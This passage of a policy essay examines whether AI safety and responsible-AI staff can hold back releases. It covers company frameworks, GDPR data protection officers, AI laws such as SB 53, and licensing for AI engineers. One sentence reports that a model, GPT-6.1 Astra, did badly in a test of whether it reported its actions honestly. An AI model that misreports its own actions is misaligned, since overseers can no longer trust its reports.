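Even so, the revision weakened the testers' position. A sufficiently bad result, which would have meant a pause under the old promise, is now part of the evidence in a Risk Report, and the company can weigh it against what competitors are doing. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, so staff who disagreed could object but not block them. By Anthropic's own reasoning, competition was the main cause. The company lost some credibility through the revision, but it removed the risk of a pause that would have been far more damaging.

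OpenAI had allowed for similar reasoning in its April 2025 framework, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. To use it, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

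A company could meet the last of these by being only slightly more careful than the worst developer. If the worst developer then lowered its standards again, others could follow. The Chinese engineer whose company aimed to be second-worst in its industry described much the same strategy. Each company might be right that its own model adds little to the existing danger, even though the total keeps growing.

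The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI instead addressed political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework but can only make recommendations, so executives can narrow what its members advise on.

### Staff influence or outside pressure?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model despite its testers' doubts, and in September 2026 it cancelled one because of its testers' results. A change in the Preparedness Framework can't explain the difference, because the same version was in force both times, although OpenAI had begun to rewrite it by September 2026.

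One possible explanation is that the testers had better evidence in 2026. They could show that GPT-6.1 Astra scored below its predecessor in two evaluations, while in 2025 they had only an impression. Another is that outside pressure had grown after the break-in at Hugging Face. By then OpenAI also had to comply with the AI Act, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it assesses risks under a European code of practice linked to that law.

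OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to block launches over deception could also have played a part, since GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in a test of whether it reported its actions honestly. No published account shows whether safety staff used that promise to win the argument. If they did, public embarrassment in 2025 gave them influence that lasted more than a year.

A reputation for caution was also useful to OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Such statements may be sincere, but they also bring good publicity. A costly delay that the company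 never announced would be a stronger sign of staff influence, but outsiders are unlikely to hear of one.

Responsible AI staff have no public case as prominent as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Their best-known successes changed products that people were already using. Twitter largely stopped using its photo-cropping software after its ethics team tested it. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw features that claimed to infer emotions from faces, as part of a wider revision of its responsible AI rules. These changes helped users, but the features probably earned the companies little. Cancelling a flagship model would normally be a much larger sacrifice, though OpenAI had a replacement within weeks.

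OpenAI's framework commits it to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons. The company could answer part of the question by publishing how often the group advised against a release, how often executives went ahead anyway, and how long each delay lasted. If the group had objected to ten releases and executives had stopped only the one that reporters were asking about, public pressure would be the likelier explanation. The advisers would deserve more of the credit if executives had also held back models that nobody outside the company knew about.

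## Would legal duties or licences give these roles more authority?

Most AI ethics and safety staff get whatever authority they have from company policy, which executives can rewrite, whereas they can't rewrite a law. Privacy officers, who oversee how a company collects and uses personal data, are the closest precedent inside technology companies, because some laws require companies to appoint and consult them. Research seems to show that broad legal duties made some of these officers powerful, while others mostly produced paperwork that protected their employers.

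### Vague laws and powerful privacy chiefs

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2011) interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. Leading companies spent heavily on privacy even though the United States had no general privacy statute and no agency devoted to the subject. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) reports that one had 30 to 40 full-time privacy employees and 400 part-time ones. At some companies, privacy specialists sat in the business units and helped design new products.

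The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was much of the reason. It can act against any "unfair or deceptive" business practice. Suppose a torch app records its users' location and mentions this deep in its privacy policy. A lawyer can confirm that the notice exists, but the FTC might still call the practice unfair because users don't expect a torch app to track them. To predict that, a company needs someone who follows the agency's cases and knows what customers would object to. Most states had also begun to require companies to disclose data breaches, so failures that could have stayed hidden became public.

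Professionalization also helped privacy chiefs. They learned through their association what the best-funded companies were doing, and could use this to argue that their own companies should do the same. One said that a request for $500,000 to do the research alone would have failed.

The European interviews suggest that detailed rules can leave in-house specialists with less authority. Germany, France and Spain all worked under the same 1995 directive. French and Spanish companies concentrated on registering their data and filing reports, so the expertise stayed with the regulators, and in-house specialists had less influence. In Germany, privacy officers had recently gained power and resources although the statute had not changed. They had allies in works councils and among employee representatives on company boards. *Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan 2024, first published in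 2015), a later book covering five countries, found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous.

These studies are better evidence of what is possible than of what is usual, because the researchers sought out leaders in the field. The studies also examined how companies managed privacy, but not how much privacy customers had. And they covered so few countries that it is hard to separate the effect of vague rules from that of other factors, such as Germany's strong works councils.

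### Privacy staff who produced paperwork

For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) looked beyond the leaders, interviewing engineers, privacy staff, lawyers and executives at firms that sell compliance products. He also watched product demonstrations and attended industry conferences between 2017 and 2019. He found that companies were using training sessions, audits and checklists in place of real protection. Many privacy staff saw their job as reducing the company's risk of a lawsuit or investigation. Good records can reduce that risk even if the product collects as much data as before.

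Engineers often made the important decisions without the privacy office. Some told Waldman that privacy was important but "Other people do privacy", according to IAPP's *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*. Companies also bought ready-made forms. In an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, Waldman compared these to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a prewritten story.

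Solove objected that many privacy staff really care about privacy. Waldman had acknowledged this in 2020, but thought they were working against strong pressures. His research can't show how many companies fit his description, and the people he met at compliance conferences may favour paperwork more than other privacy staff do. Neither he nor Bamberger and Mulligan measured changes in customers' privacy.

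### How a company's own forms become the legal test

Waldman's explanation comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied why job discrimination persisted in the United States long after Congress banned it. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, called the process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to control end up shaping what it means. It has six stages:

1. Legislators pass a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but does not define it.
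2. Company lawyers and personnel managers interpret the law as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They create policies, training courses and complaint procedures to reduce that risk.
4. The company handles complaints through these procedures, so its own staff decide what the law means from day to day.
5. When an employee sues, the company cites the procedures in its defence, and other employees conclude that they have no case.
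6. Judges come to treat the existence of the procedures as evidence that the company obeyed the law.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last stage on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such procedures without checking them. Under the company's policy in one later case, a woman was supposed to report harassment first to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. The court ruled for the company and wrote that "any reasonable policy will do".

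*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examines who won in the same opinions. Each policy that a judge accepted unchecked cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43%, one such policy would lower that chance to about 20%. An unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and found adequate. Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. But the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

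Edelman's account helps reconcile the research on privacy officers. A vague duty makes an expert valuable as long as executives don't know what will satisfy the regulator. Once regulators or courts start to accept a standard set of forms, the company needs only someone to fill them in. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American privacy chiefs while the FTC was still defining its expectations. By the time of Waldman's research, vendors were selling the forms. The two studies may describe different stages of one process, as well as different companies.

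*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, argues that turning law into management procedure does not always harm equality. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which diversity training did little, while hiring and promotion targets for which companies were accountable to the government increased the number of women and minority managers. A legal duty therefore seems more likely to help staff if someone outside the company checks the result. Such checks are difficult in AI safety because nobody can count the catastrophes a test prevented.

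### Protected advisers under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives privacy staff unusually strong protection. Public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer. Under Article 38, the employer must involve the officer early in all matters involving personal data and provide the necessary resources. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and can have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest.

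The officer cannot block anything. If a company wants to scan job applicants' social media accounts, it must ask for the officer's advice on the privacy risks, but it can go ahead even if the officer objects. On the five-step scale, the officer has a right to escalate combined with the job protection of the top step, and so can object repeatedly without losing the job.

The job protection is also limited. Article 38 forbids dismissing officers for performing their tasks, but an employer may try to give another reason. German law is stricter and generally requires serious grounds for dismissal. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer after deciding to outsource the work. German courts found that outsourcing was not sufficient grounds, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may set such a strict standard as long as it does not undermine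 the GDPR's aims. A similar rule might have protected the last seven members of Microsoft's ethics and society team, whose work the company said was moving elsewhere.

In 2023, regulators from 25 European countries and regions checked how the rules were working. The European Data Protection Board's report of January 2024 drew on more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had clear tasks and received no instructions on how to do them. But regulators also found officers who lacked enough resources, had not been given all the tasks the law requires, or did not report to top management.

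Article 38 seems to have made it safer to give advice without ensuring that companies follow it. In a survey published the same month by noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, 74% of more than 1,000 data protection professionals said that inspectors would find relevant violations at an average company. The figure may be too high, because noyb wants stricter enforcement and the respondents chose to take part, but these professionals have little reason to exaggerate the failures of their own field.

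### What AI laws give staff

No major AI law creates an officer with the same protection. The EU's AI Act comes closest in its rules on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. An employer that uses one must assign people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to oversee it, wording that IAPP had welcomed in a draft. These overseers, such as a recruiter who reviews the rankings, must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output. But they work for the company that uses the system, and the requirement gives a fairness engineer at the company that built it no right to delay its release.

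These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties for hiring systems could start as late as December 2027.

Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice asks these developers to assign responsibility for such risks, fund the work and avoid retaliating against staff who raise concerns. A safety researcher can use the code to ask for more computing time, but the company chooses who makes the final decision on a release. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the Act, but this protection is less useful while the relevant rule has yet to take effect.

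California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, specifically protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop frontier models. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

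Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors. This is a legal right to escalate concerns, but a quarterly update will often come too late to affect a launch planned for the following week.

The protection hardly helps responsible AI staff, because a problem such as a hiring system that marks down women is not a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would protect an engineer who reports the discrimination if it is illegal, but not one who complains that a lawful product treats people badly.

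SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so executives who skip a review that their framework requires may be breaking the law. But the company writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Edelman described courts gradually coming to accept companies' own procedures as compliance, whereas SB 53 defines compliance that way from the start. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

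New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An early version of the bill contained whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them before passing it, so safety staff must rely on the state's general employment law. Both states' laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

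| Law | Staff it helps most | Nearest step on the scale | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection officers | 3, with the job protection of step 5 | Whether to follow the advice |
| EU AI Act | People who oversee high-risk systems in use | None over releases | Who approves a release inside the company |
| SB 53 | AI safety staff at frontier developers | 3 | What its safety framework promises |
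| RAISE Act | No particular group | None | What its safety plan promises |

### Lawsuits and federal inquiries

A law can also strengthen staff indirectly, by making it expensive to ignore them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a tester had predicted such an attack in a memo, the state could use it as evidence, much as a prosecutor can use a safety officer's ignored warning.

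The FTC is now examining AI companies under the same broad power that strengthened privacy chiefs. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. Neither company can be sure what the FTC will consider unfair. By Bamberger and Mulligan's account, that uncertainty should make people who can judge a product's risks more valuable.

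Legal duties could also make companies more secretive. American courts often let a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, so executives may tell staff to send their concerns to the legal department and put less in writing. Influence would then shift from testers to lawyers. To avoid liability, a company may also choose not to run a test whose result it would have to explain in court. SB 53's reporting rules only partly limit this, because they let each developer describe its own approach to testing.

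### The proposal to license AI engineers

Some scholars want to give AI developers a legal reason to refuse unethical work. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) wrote in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that developers had asked them at conferences whether to risk their jobs over work the developers considered unethical. A developer or company ethicist who finds that a hiring tool discriminates can tell management, but management may replace them with somebody who keeps quiet.

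One proposal would require a licence for anyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI, with a national register and one binding code of conduct. An employer could still dismiss a developer who refused to break the code, but any licensed replacement would have to refuse too.

Developers can block a task by refusing it only if almost all of them refuse. Suppose a company could give the task to any of 20 developers, each with an independent 90% chance of refusing. The company would have an 88% chance of finding someone willing. If the fear of losing a licence raised the refusal rate to 99%, that chance would fall to 18%. A voluntary code is unlikely to produce a refusal rate that high.

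In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) calls an engineer's licence a "shield" against upper management. Under Sharma's plan, engineers would need accredited training and would have to follow their profession's standards. A professional board could fine or suspend those who broke them, and people harmed by an AI system could sue for malpractice. Courts would judge engineers by whether they followed accepted practice, not by whether the product turned out badly. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to press engineers to cut corners. In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) argue that without a regulated profession, legislators who turn ethical principles into rules have nobody to impose those rules on.

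Most American engineers have no licence, although Sharma presents licensing as normal in every other kind of engineering. They don't need one because most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers and similar companies. These employees are the closest counterparts of engineers at an AI company, so licensing AI engineers would require legislators to impose a rule that they have mostly declined to impose on engineers who design cars and aircraft.

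### Objections to a licence

A licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge. In 2000 the Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature. American engineering boards introduced a software exam in 2013 anyway, and dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it in the first five sittings. Sharma replies that professions usually begin with crude minimum standards and improve them, and that AI already has some, such as checking training data for bias. That is a fair answer for basic competence, but it is less convincing for the disputes that divide staff from executives, such as how dangerous a model has to be before the company should hold it back.

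Established companies could also control who enters the profession and what its rules require, because they employ many of the experts who would write the exam and can afford the training and insurance. Strümke and colleagues warn that large technology companies might support a professional body to influence its code, which would be a new form of ethics washing. The malpractice standard carries a similar risk. If all the leading developers test a model for two weeks before release, two weeks becomes accepted practice, and an engineer who asks for six has no professional rule to cite. Sharma concedes that licensing can create barriers to entry, but argues that it would also help engineers leave large companies and start their own.

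A profession can use its power to expel incompetent members against those whose views or disclosures are inconvenient. Sharma mentions doctors who lost their licences for spreading misinformation about vaccines, and notes that this met some resistance. An AI board might discipline a researcher who published a warning that most of the profession considered exaggerated, or who revealed an employer's confidential test results. Strict entry requirements could also shut out people who find faults in AI systems but have no engineering degree, such as journalists, social scientists and users harmed by a system. Legislators could reduce these risks by requiring licences only for people who build or approve high-risk systems, and leaving anyone free to test and criticise those systems.

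AI companies make decisions in teams. A surgeon can refuse to operate, but an engineer who refuses to write one part of a model may only delay it until a colleague takes over. It can also be unclear who counts as an AI engineer, since the work involves people who collect data, design interfaces and set launch dates. A licence for engineers would not in itself help the fairness specialists or capability testers whose warnings engineers have to act on.

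In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) propose a regulated "AI architect" who would certify a finished product, much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. If the law required that certificate before release, no executive could remove the architect's right to sign off, and a professional body outside the company could punish an architect who signed carelessly.

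The company could still dismiss an architect who refused to sign and look for one who would, so the role would also need protection like that in Article 38. The architect also could not check the work of hundreds of people alone. NASA's safety office had to sign a certificate before each shuttle flight, but it relied on the shuttle programme's analysis because it could not afford to do its own. An AI architect would need testers and computing time that the product team did not control.
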